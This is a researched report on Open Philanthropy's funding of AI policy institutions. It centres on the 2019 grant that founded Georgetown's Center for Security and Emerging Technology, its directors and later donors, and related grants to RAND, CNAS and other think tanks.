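# Effective altruist funding of AI policy institutions and the founding of CSET

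## The movement, its main funder and how policy influence can be shown

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and act on the ways to do the most good with their money and time. Since 2015, donors close to the movement have paid to create or sustain organisations that advise governments on artificial intelligence, chiefly in Washington, London and Brussels. The largest of these donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former reporter. They give through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Their largest early grant for AI policy was $55 million in January 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

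People disagree about how much this money changed what governments did, and the argument has become heated. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

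The movement's primer, *Effective altruism in depth*, credits scholars at Oxford with first formalising the idea and counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Effective altruists start from the claim that some ways of helping do hundreds of times more good than others at the same cost. For example, rich countries' governments typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Effective altruists also try to be impartial, counting a stranger abroad, an animal or a person not yet born as much as a neighbour, and they look for large problems that few others work on. Many of them hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, a view called longtermism. These commitments lead fairly directly to concern about AI. If AI ended human control over the future, every later generation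 would be worse off, and for a long time hardly anyone was working to prevent that.

### The donors and their grantmaker

In 2011, Moskovitz and Tuna founded Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of this work. In *Our Story*, they recall that most people advised them to follow their passions, but that a conversation with Holden Karnofsky about iodised salt changed their approach. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of their results. GiveWell and Good Ventures started a joint project, GiveWell Labs, to look into any cause. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

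Good Ventures has no staff. Open Philanthropy employs the people who investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures, or sometimes a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donor suggests where the money should go), provides the money. "An Open Philanthropy grant" therefore means a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended and somebody else paid. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* why it was a limited liability company and not a foundation. The company gave up a tax deduction on its running costs, but its staff could work on gifts to advocacy groups outside the ordinary charitable category and conceivably, he wrote, on political contributions. The company does not file the tax forms that non-profits file, though the foundations paying the grants still do.

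Both donors joined the company's five-member board, and they still make the final decision on what they fund. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. On AI, however, Tuna describes deferring more to others. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she said that her heart had been in global health for most of her time in philanthropy and that she had not fully felt her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind by watching the technology advance and by trusting the people closest to it. Understanding the early AI grants therefore means looking mainly at what the staff thought.

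For most of its history the team worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The new name marks an attempt to serve other donors too. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025). The organisation has also moved closer to policy work of its own. Its page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Coefficient Giving*, lists Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, as its first Managing Director of Public Policy, in charge of US AI policy and government relations.

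### Why the funder took up AI

In August 2015 the field was small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) named two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer groups. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first grants that year, and in 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority.

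Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term on which the case rests. "Transformative AI" is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, he added three more specific conditions, any one of which would probably be enough:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
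- AI systems could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

AI could meet the last condition without having anything like a human mind, so a government could worry about transformative AI in this sense without taking any view on superintelligence. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observed that some scholars had taken up the term.

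Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, that is by 2036, at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% at the very least. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he thought were mostly off the cuff, and found few trends worth extrapolating. What moved him was a long series of conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all of them close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. (Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic.)

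Karnofsky acknowledged that this was a narrow base for a forecast, since the three were junior and unrepresentative, and outsiders could not check undocumented conversations. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His team had asked 35 researchers outside its circle to talk, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined. Luke Muehlhauser, who later led the funder's AI policy grantmaking, still described the 10% view as "very contentious" in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*.

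The decision did not depend on a high probability, because the funder accepts long odds where the stakes are large enough. It ranks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether more money would achieve anything), and Karnofsky thought the stakes here more than made up for a 90% discount. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that the estimate felt very bold in 2016 and count it among early views that now seem accurate or even conservative. They have a fair point about the forecast, but a good forecast of when a technology will arrive does not show whether the grants made in response did any good.

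Karnofsky worried most about tractability. He divided the catastrophic risks from AI into accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a government or terrorist group uses the technology to do harm. He wanted institutions with real policy expertise to work through scenarios in advance, especially for misuse. But he also thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be useless or harmful, and he feared that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention and so bring on such regulation. He therefore looked for institutions that could credibly analyse whether and when governments should step in, even if their advice for years was to do nothing.

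Four years later, Open Philanthropy called this difficulty "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. In the funder's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser used an invented example to show how this uncertainty reduces a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 units on average, or one unit per $25,000. If the chance of benefit stays the same but the other 60% splits into a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the grant is worth 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. A funder that seeks rare successes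 can therefore tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its early policy money into research, training, and better advice for governments. Muehlhauser placed CSET in the last category. He added that the funder would back useful work whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI, so a grant is poor evidence that its recipients share the donors' beliefs. By the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the caution about government had softened. They wanted governments to use many of the policy tools they already had, and thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. They also listed think tanks and fellowships leading into government offices among the things worth funding.

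### From a report to a law

A think tank is a research organisation, usually a non-profit, whose staff write more for policymakers than for other scholars. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do and bars it from backing candidates, but leaves it free to publish research and explain it to officials. Think tanks publish reports, but much of their influence, if they have any, comes through private briefings, where analysts can answer officials' current questions.

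Analysts also testify before congressional committees. Testimony is easy to document because it goes into the public record, but committees choose their witnesses and often know roughly what they will say. Congress sometimes sets up temporary commissions to study a subject, which give outside experts more time to influence policy than a hearing does. Commission members and staff may turn the experts' ideas into recommendations, sometimes with draft legal text attached. Finally, think tank staff take government jobs, where they can act on their ideas as officials instead of having to persuade one.

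Muehlhauser opened his account of the funder's policy grants with a case that involved several of these routes. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter, then at Harvard, and several colleagues wrote a report for it on controlling the Soviet arsenal. Shortly before the report came out, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. He joined the Defense Department in 1993 and helped to run the programme. Muehlhauser offered the story as an example of how much good such work can do, but cautioned that he was not claiming that AI resembles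 loose nuclear weapons.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The Nunn-Lugar story is also a good test case for proving influence, because it is well documented but its central question is still open. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe the latter, so every estimate depends on a judgement about what other people would have done.

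Grant records show who paid, how much, when, and what the donor hoped for. They are written before any results exist, so they don't show what the grants achieved. They are also incomplete. Berger warned in his 2025 review that the funder's database generally left out money it had advised other donors to give, and since the funder was renamed, each of its funds has displayed its own selection of grants in place of one central database. Even a complete list would need interpreting, since many grants cover several purposes. Muehlhauser sorted the AI grants by the share that went to policy work (under 35%, 35 to 90%, or over 90%) and described his figures as "just guesses".

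A different test is to compare a think tank's published proposals with what a government later did. If an unusual phrase or numerical threshold appears in both, the think tank may have influenced the policy. But the official and the analyst may have read the same earlier paper, or the official may have requested the report to support a decision that was already partly made. Dates can rule out influence if the report appeared after the policy was drafted and its author had not briefed the drafters beforehand, but dates alone cannot prove influence.

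To learn how influence worked, one usually has to ask the people who were there. Nunn recalled in 1995 that Carter's report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. Carter described the same briefing more modestly, writing with William Perry that the two senators and their aides turned out to be already working on a similar scheme. Carter's version deserves some extra weight, because people seldom understate their own part in a success. Most testimony about influence overstates it, because former officials like to have been decisive, grantees need to show donors results, and opponents of a policy may prefer to blame a well-funded network for it.

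Documents that agencies release under disclosure laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, are less likely to be distorted by vanity. An appointment letter or a salary agreement can establish when a think tank's employee worked in a given office and who paid them. It does not show why the office wanted that person or whether they changed anyone's mind. Agencies also withhold and redact material, so a gap in the file proves little.

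Outcome data come last in the chain and concern the policy itself. According to the tally Muehlhauser cites, the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles by 2013. The successor states might have scrapped some of those weapons without aid, so the law may not account for the whole reduction. The tally also doesn't show how much credit belongs to Carter, the foundations or the Senate, because it would be the same if the senators' aides had finished their own scheme without Carter.

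## Why CSET was founded, according to the grant documents

On 28 February 2019 Georgetown University announced that it would host a new think tank on security and technology. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, confirmed in three sentences that Open Philanthropy was supporting it and referred readers to a longer page for the reasons. That page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is Open Philanthropy's main public account of why it wanted CSET to exist. As grant investigator, Muehlhauser was responsible for examining the proposal, but someone else wrote the page. Because he and CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, the names and job titles are probably right and any criticism of CSET is likely to be mild, although the page lists the risks fairly frankly.

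Open Philanthropy spread the $55 million over five years, an average of $11 million a year. That was about eleven times the 2015 budget of either of the field's two main institutes. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment, and noted that it still gave less each year for AI than for global health or for scientific research.

### The director, the team and the goals

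Much of the case rested on Jason Matheny, the founding director. Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reports that he headed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, from 2015 to 2018. He also co-chaired the task force behind the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. When the grant was made public, he was already a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018.

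Open Philanthropy checked his standing by talking to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him and thought him well informed and credible. According to a footnote, these conversations were in effect reference checks and took place "on background", which in Washington means that the listener may use the information but may not name the speaker. This is not unusual, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how many people Open Philanthropy consulted or whether any of them had doubts.

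Open Philanthropy also liked Matheny's outlook, and thought him unusually attentive to the dangers of new technologies. He had worked for years in global health, contributed to the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on growing meat from cells. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. That interest is close to a definition of effective altruism, though the term does not appear in the text.

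The page includes short biographies of seven other members of the founding team, most of whom had backgrounds in security. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a senior analyst and scientist at the Department of Homeland Security and a programme manager at IARPA. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council staff and then spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity and statecraft. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, came from the research firm Gartner.

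Helen Toner, the director of strategy and plans, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy also funds. None of the seven biographies includes technical research on AI safety, although Open Philanthropy expected the group to give "safety-conscious advice".

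CSET had set itself three main goals:

- Assess how key technologies are developing around the world, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers.
- Write reports and give briefings for those policymakers, with practical options.
- Train staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in the policy community.

These goals do not include reducing catastrophic risk, and almost any think tank concerned with security and technology could have adopted them. The funder's hope of reducing such risk therefore depended on who pursued them, which helps explain why so much of the page is about Matheny and his colleagues. The goal of training people for policy work is also relevant to later disputes about CSET's former staff, because those who took government jobs were doing what CSET and its funder had publicly said they wanted.

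### The argument from scarce advice

Open Philanthropy predicted that if AI research kept moving quickly, people would increasingly call on governments to act. Governments might respond with large spending decisions or regulation, and either could greatly change AI's benefits and risks. Whether the change would be for the better depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it made sense to improve the advice officials would have when the time came, without first settling what they should do.

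Matheny told Georgetown University that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply, and that CSET would work only on AI until it could meet that demand. The funder called the shortage one of the most important gaps it knew of, and did not expect a better chance to fill it for some time.

This reasoning suits a funder that is unsure which policies would help, since good information should be useful under many of them. But better information doesn't necessarily lead officials to reduce risk. An accurate study of a rival's technology can be as useful to a government that wants to win an arms race as to one that wants to avoid it. To conclude that better advice would lower risk, the funder needed a view about what security officials were getting wrong, and it took that view from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy.

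### Danzig on superiority and security

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) argued that a country can be ahead of all its rivals in military technology and still not be safe. The report was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. Danzig was writing for the national security community and did not ask it to give up its main aim of military technological superiority, which CNAS described as an appropriate priority at the report's launch.

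Danzig drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to argue that new technologies that are complex, opaque and closely interconnected will sometimes fail. He expected the military to lose control of its own AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems through accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning properties of a whole system that can't be found in any one of its parts. His example of an emergent effect was the First World War, which he regarded as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology.

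Danzig argued that deterrence, the usual justification for technological superiority, works only on people who intend harm and so does not prevent accidents. He thought superiority might even make accidents more likely, because other countries nearly always acquire a new technology soon after the first one develops it, and they will probably spend less on safety and set lower standards. As more militaries field such systems, more interactions between the systems can go wrong. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to raise the risk of losing control. He thought nobody could estimate this risk reliably, and he saw no way to eliminate it. He also saw little benefit in the common remedy of keeping "humans in the loop", so that a person must approve what a machine does, and expected that benefit to shrink over time.

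His recommendations were meant to limit the damage. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents with some of the energy they put into planning for attacks. He also wanted agencies to design systems from the start to fail less badly and recover more easily, because the insecurity of computer networks had shown how hard it is to add control after everyone depends on a technology. His last proposal, which he considered the most demanding, was that the United States work with its opponents to help them control their own systems through shared reporting, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties, since a pathogen or an AI system that another country released by accident could harm Americans too.

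Open Philanthropy applied Danzig's argument to advanced AI. It thought that some of the most important risks were accidents, or emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears that it will otherwise lose its weapons to an enemy. It also thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these risks much worse, so officials who took accidents seriously might reduce them. Danzig gave the funder a way to express its concern about catastrophe in terms that defence officials already used, and with the authority of a former Secretary of the Navy.

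Danzig was not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy, however. In August 2017 it had recommended $260,000 to CNAS so that he could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It said it broadly agreed with many of his concerns. Helen Toner, who was on CSET's founding team by early 2019, investigated the grant. In September 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a further $400,352 and wrote that the earlier grant had "allowed Dr. Danzig to produce" the report. Four months later, in a footnote to the CSET page, it disclosed only that it had paid for "outreach about the report".

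Danzig had a draft before the money arrived, so the funder did not buy his opinion. It chose an argument it liked, helped publish and spread it, and then cited it as a reason for a grant more than 200 times as large as the first one to CNAS. The argument may still be right, but the report is weak evidence that the security establishment had reached this view without the funder's help. Danzig has stayed connected with the subject, and gave CSET between $1,000 and $14,999 in 2025 (CSET 2026).

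### The risks the funder listed

Open Philanthropy named four risks. People understood advanced AI so poorly that it might be too early to give useful advice. By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might prompt regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its agreement with CSET's plans and its support for them. The last risk was that new organisations run into problems nobody anticipates.

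The worry about timing looks less serious in hindsight, at least on the question of whether there would be demand for CSET's work. In 2021 CSET reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had cited its research. CSET chose these examples to show its success, and citations do not prove that its advice was good, but it had clearly found an audience.

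The fear of early regulation is harder to assess. Open Philanthropy did not return to it on either of the grant pages it published for CSET in 2021. There is also no fixed standard for judging the outcome, because Open Philanthropy became less cautious about government over the years and might later have considered a law overdue that seemed premature when CSET opened.

The list omits the risk that the centre might encourage the pursuit of superiority that Danzig had warned about. The funder had just named arms races among the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and it was about to pay former intelligence officers to study the technology of America's rivals for American security officials, but it did not consider this risk in public. Perhaps it thought Matheny's caution was enough protection. The risk became a practical concern in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced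 chips to China.

CSET's recent activities address both technological competition and the risks of advanced AI. According to CSET (2026), its first spring symposium, in April 2025, was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, and an official who had overseen export controls gave the main speech. That summer CSET also held a closed workshop on AI systems that carry out AI research, a subject much closer to the funder's original worries. Its priorities for the following year included the rivalry between the American and Chinese technology industries and the security of the most advanced AI.

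### What happened when Matheny left

The risk concerning Matheny is the easiest to test, because he left just over two years after the grant. On 8 March 2021, CSET announced on Twitter that he was going to the White House. The government technology news site FedScoop reported that he would hold three titles across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Murdick became CSET's interim director.

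Open Philanthropy later gave CSET more support on top of the original grant. It added $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge, and recommended another $38.9 million over three years that August. It explained the August grant in four sentences, which describe CSET and give the purpose as general support with an emphasis on security and AI. They don't mention Matheny's departure or any reconsideration.

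The funder had promised only to reconsider, so an increase was consistent with that promise. It may well have reviewed Murdick's plans and liked them. The publicly stated reasons came from the grantee. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, published in the student newspaper The Hoya, Murdick said the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was "validation" of a model that was starting to affect policy. Tessa Baker, still director of operations, said in the same article that the funder could trust CSET to pursue the mission in its grant agreement. In its own statement, CSET called the money a vote of confidence in its work and its policy outcomes. Any grantee would say such things after a large gift, though they are reasonable guesses about the funder's motives.

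Another explanation fits the documents at least as well. CSET existed partly to prepare people for important policy jobs, and its director had just taken one. The funder had listed such a move as a risk in Matheny's case, but it was a goal for everyone else at CSET. CSET presented these moves as an achievement, noting that former staff were now working at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the two bodies Matheny had joined. He never returned as director. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a much larger research organisation, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny*.

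Murdick led CSET for about four and a half years before moving to another post at Georgetown University, where he runs a project on learning with AI. Toner replaced him on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim director when CSET issued its 2026 annual report, but CSET has since dropped "interim" from her title on *Our Team*. All three directors belonged to the founding team, so no outsider has taken the centre in another direction, a risk the funder may have worried about in 2019.

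CSET's funding had changed by the time a former Open Philanthropy employee was running it. CSET (2026) thanked Google.org, Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation, among others, for gifts made in 2025, but not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The relationship may not have ended, since CSET had expected the earlier grants to last until 2025.

### The grant in the funder's 2020 account

Almost two years after founding CSET, Open Philanthropy explained how the grant fitted into the rest of its work on AI governance. Its grants tended to go to four kinds of work:

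- Research into how AI may develop and which policy goals would actually help, for example at GovAI.
- Research and advocacy for goals that the funder had already come to favour, such as better ways to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended.
- Efforts to bring able people into the field, including scholarships and career advice.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, especially on matters such as technology competition between great powers. CSET was one example and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, was the other.

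These categories overlapped in practice. CSET was supposed to train people as well as advise governments, and Andrew Lohn, whose work the funder cited as an example of research and advocacy, is now a senior fellow there. In a footnote to the essay, the funder admitted that it had no concrete list of policy goals to support, because its expectations about their effects were still changing a great deal. This counts against the idea that the donors founded CSET to carry out a finished legislative programme, and it means they had no fixed list of results to measure CSET against.

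The essay cited the Nunn-Lugar Act on Soviet nuclear weapons as a model of what such grants might achieve. The law provided hundreds of millions of dollars, and Joe Biden, who was in the Senate when it passed, called it the most cost-effective national security spending in American history. Open Philanthropy conceded that it might never fund anything as effective on AI, and said it was not recommending aggressive arms control for AI as an urgent priority.

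CSET's founding resembles that example. In both cases, foundations paid experts whom security officials already trusted, and a leading expert later joined the government. But the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for work on one urgent problem, and hardly anyone in Washington thought securing loose warheads would be bad. Open Philanthropy was paying for a permanent staff to advise on problems that had mostly not arisen yet, and it was unsure which solutions would do good. Another difference is that Nunn-Lugar paid former adversaries to make their weapons safer, much like Danzig's proposal to help opponents control their technology, while CSET's goals included studying other countries' technology but did not include cooperating with those countries.

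### What the documents leave out

The stated reasons also vary with the audience. In Georgetown University's announcement, Matheny spoke of "profound benefits" and "new risks", and the university stressed the ethics of new technology. The grant page also covers accidents, arms races and first strikes. Open Philanthropy mentioned only in a footnote to the 2020 essay that its AI work belonged to a portfolio motivated by longtermism. None of this was secret, since the funder had published its general views on AI in 2016 and the grant page links to them. But an official who read only the university's announcement would have learned that a donor wanted better analysis of AI, and very little about why the donor thought that analysis was worth $55 million.

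The documents also give little detail about how CSET came about. Georgetown won the centre over several other leading universities, but neither Georgetown nor Open Philanthropy explained who made that choice, or whether Matheny proposed the idea to Open Philanthropy or Open Philanthropy proposed it to him. The grant page gives no estimate of the chance of success and no test that CSET would have to pass to keep its funding. The grant agreement that Tessa Baker mentioned in 2021 may include such terms. Open Philanthropy did not reproduce that agreement on any of its three CSET grant pages, so outsiders cannot compare what the centre did with what it promised its donors.

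## Where the money went, according to grant databases

Three publicly recorded grants to CSET total $101.92 million: a founding grant of $55 million, $8 million in January 2021, and the $38.92 million listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The terms of the grants are private.

Published totals differ. When the 2021 money arrived, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, which took total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Adding $42 million to the original $55 million gives $97 million, which the press has also reported. But the two grants from 2021 add up to $46.92 million. The difference may come from the January grant, which people seem to have counted in different ways at the time. The Hoya described the $42 million as CSET's third round of funding, while Murdick, in the same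 article, called it the second.

CSET's phrase "more than $100 million" is ambiguous too, since it could include gifts from smaller donors. But CSET's annual report for 2023 listed Open Philanthropy alone at $100 million or more, which is consistent with $101.92 million but not with $97 million. A search for Georgetown University instead of CSET returns a slightly higher total, because Open Philanthropy also funded a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy there, with $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 in 2022.

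The 2023 list also allows an estimate of how much CSET depended on Open Philanthropy. CSET reported a range for each of the other donors. The next largest, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, had each given between $1 million and $6 million. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 82% of the money if all the other donors gave the most their ranges allow, and about 95% if they gave the least.

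Hewlett's money had a narrower purpose. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records $2 million in November 2019 for a team working on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. The team was to start with four topics, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. According to CSET, Hewlett later added $3 million, for a total of $5 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants were for general support, which CSET could spend largely as it saw fit. Murdick thought this freedom set the centre apart from other think tanks, whose researchers often have to produce whatever a short-term project requires.

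### CSET without its founding donor

CSET expected the 2021 money to last through 2025, and it seems to have had to find other donors since. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. The 13 donors whom CSET thanked for gifts made in 2025 gave at least $2.4 million in total. The total could be much higher, because two of them, Google.org and Craig Falls, are in a top bracket that starts at $1 million and has no upper limit. CSET may also have had savings. Still, the list suggests that nobody had yet replaced Open Philanthropy on a similar scale.

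Two other CSET donor lists are no evidence that Open Philanthropy gave anything new, because both appear to add up gifts over many years. CSET's report for 2024 moved Open Philanthropy from the "$100,000,000+" bracket to one marked "$10,000,000+", and its *Funding Policy* also lists it there. Donors do not take back old gifts, so CSET had widened its top bracket.

More of the known donors are now companies. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $99,999 in 2025, and Nvidia, which sells the chips whose export CSET studies, gave less than $15,000. CSET has also started CSET Forum, a membership programme for companies, foundations and individuals. CSET's policy is that researchers and policymakers' questions determine what it studies, and it requires employees to disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. It keeps those disclosures in an internal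 register, so outsiders cannot fully check how well the system works.

CSET remained active as the large grants ran down. In 2025 its staff testified before House and Senate committees, and one team examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts related to AI. In October CSET set up an advisory board with six founding members, including Alan Estevez, who had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department. Its annual reports do not yet cover 2026.

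Hewlett may become more important to the whole field. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* records only a 12-month grant of $275,000 to CSET in October 2024. But The Quantum Insider's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100 Million Initiative Supporting Quantum and Emerging Technology Security* reports that the foundation has since announced a five-year, $100 million programme on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That is about as much as Open Philanthropy gave CSET, though Hewlett will spread it over many recipients and three technologies.

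### Other recipients

Open Philanthropy paid to create CSET and then to keep it going. At RAND, it paid for new programmes inside an institution that had been advising the American government since the 1940s. Such a programme can start with a reputation and contacts that a new think tank would need years to build, but the donor has less say over the host institution.

Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were unusual because they were discretionary, meaning that Matheny, by then RAND's president, chose which programmes to fund. The first, of $5.5 million in April 2023, went to a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, so it was partly backing Matheny himself, as it had in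 2019. Six months later it gave another $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million, given in May 2025 for the same four purposes. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The record of that gift is undated, but it must come from between July 2024, the date of an earlier gift it mentions, and November 2025, when the funder changed its name. The gifts of known size total $24.5 million.

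By 2018, CNAS had received $660,352 from Open Philanthropy for Danzig's report and follow-up work. Open Philanthropy was still a donor in the year to September 2024, when CNAS listed it among those who had given $500,000 or more. Amazon, Microsoft, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and a US Defense Department agency were listed in the same group. With so many large donors, it would be hard to attribute the think tank's positions to any one of them.

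The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a smaller think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. Its largest known grant, for general support, was $11,510,081 over two years, according to a copy of the grant text on the aggregator site Longterm Wiki (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*). That is roughly $5.8 million a year, about half the yearly average of CSET's founding grant.

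| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's report and talks | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Renewed support for the same work | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | October 2023 to September 2024 | $500,000 or more | Not stated | CNAS |
| Georgetown University | December 2021 | $246,564 | Policy fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
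| Georgetown University | 2022 | $239,061 | Policy fellowship | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Four programmes, including China studies | Good Ventures |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four programmes | Good Ventures |
| RAND | Between July 2024 and November 2025 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
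| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support for two years | Longterm Wiki |

Grants with exact amounts, including those to CSET, total about $139 million. The true total is higher because Open Philanthropy also gave to RAND in July 2024 and to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2024, and it has funded GovAI and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices.

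### What the databases leave out

Open Philanthropy's database usually left out gifts it had advised on, and it has nothing on donors who decided for themselves. Only CSET's own lists show that the Musk Foundation gave the centre at least $1 million. Few recipients publish lists that detailed, and even those give ranges instead of exact amounts.

Discretionary gifts leave a different gap in the records. Good Ventures names the four RAND programmes that shared $10.5 million in October 2023, but not how much each received, which only RAND and perhaps the funder know. If most of the money went to the graduate school, the gift funded rather little AI policy work, but if most went to the research fund, it may have funded a great deal.

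Recipients can also pass money on. CSET runs its own grant programme, Foundational Research Grants. In 2024 one of its grantees, the non-profit OpenMined, helped Anthropic and the British government carry out a joint testing exercise. Someone looking for Open Philanthropy's role in that exercise would find at most a grant to CSET, and could not tell whose money had reached OpenMined.

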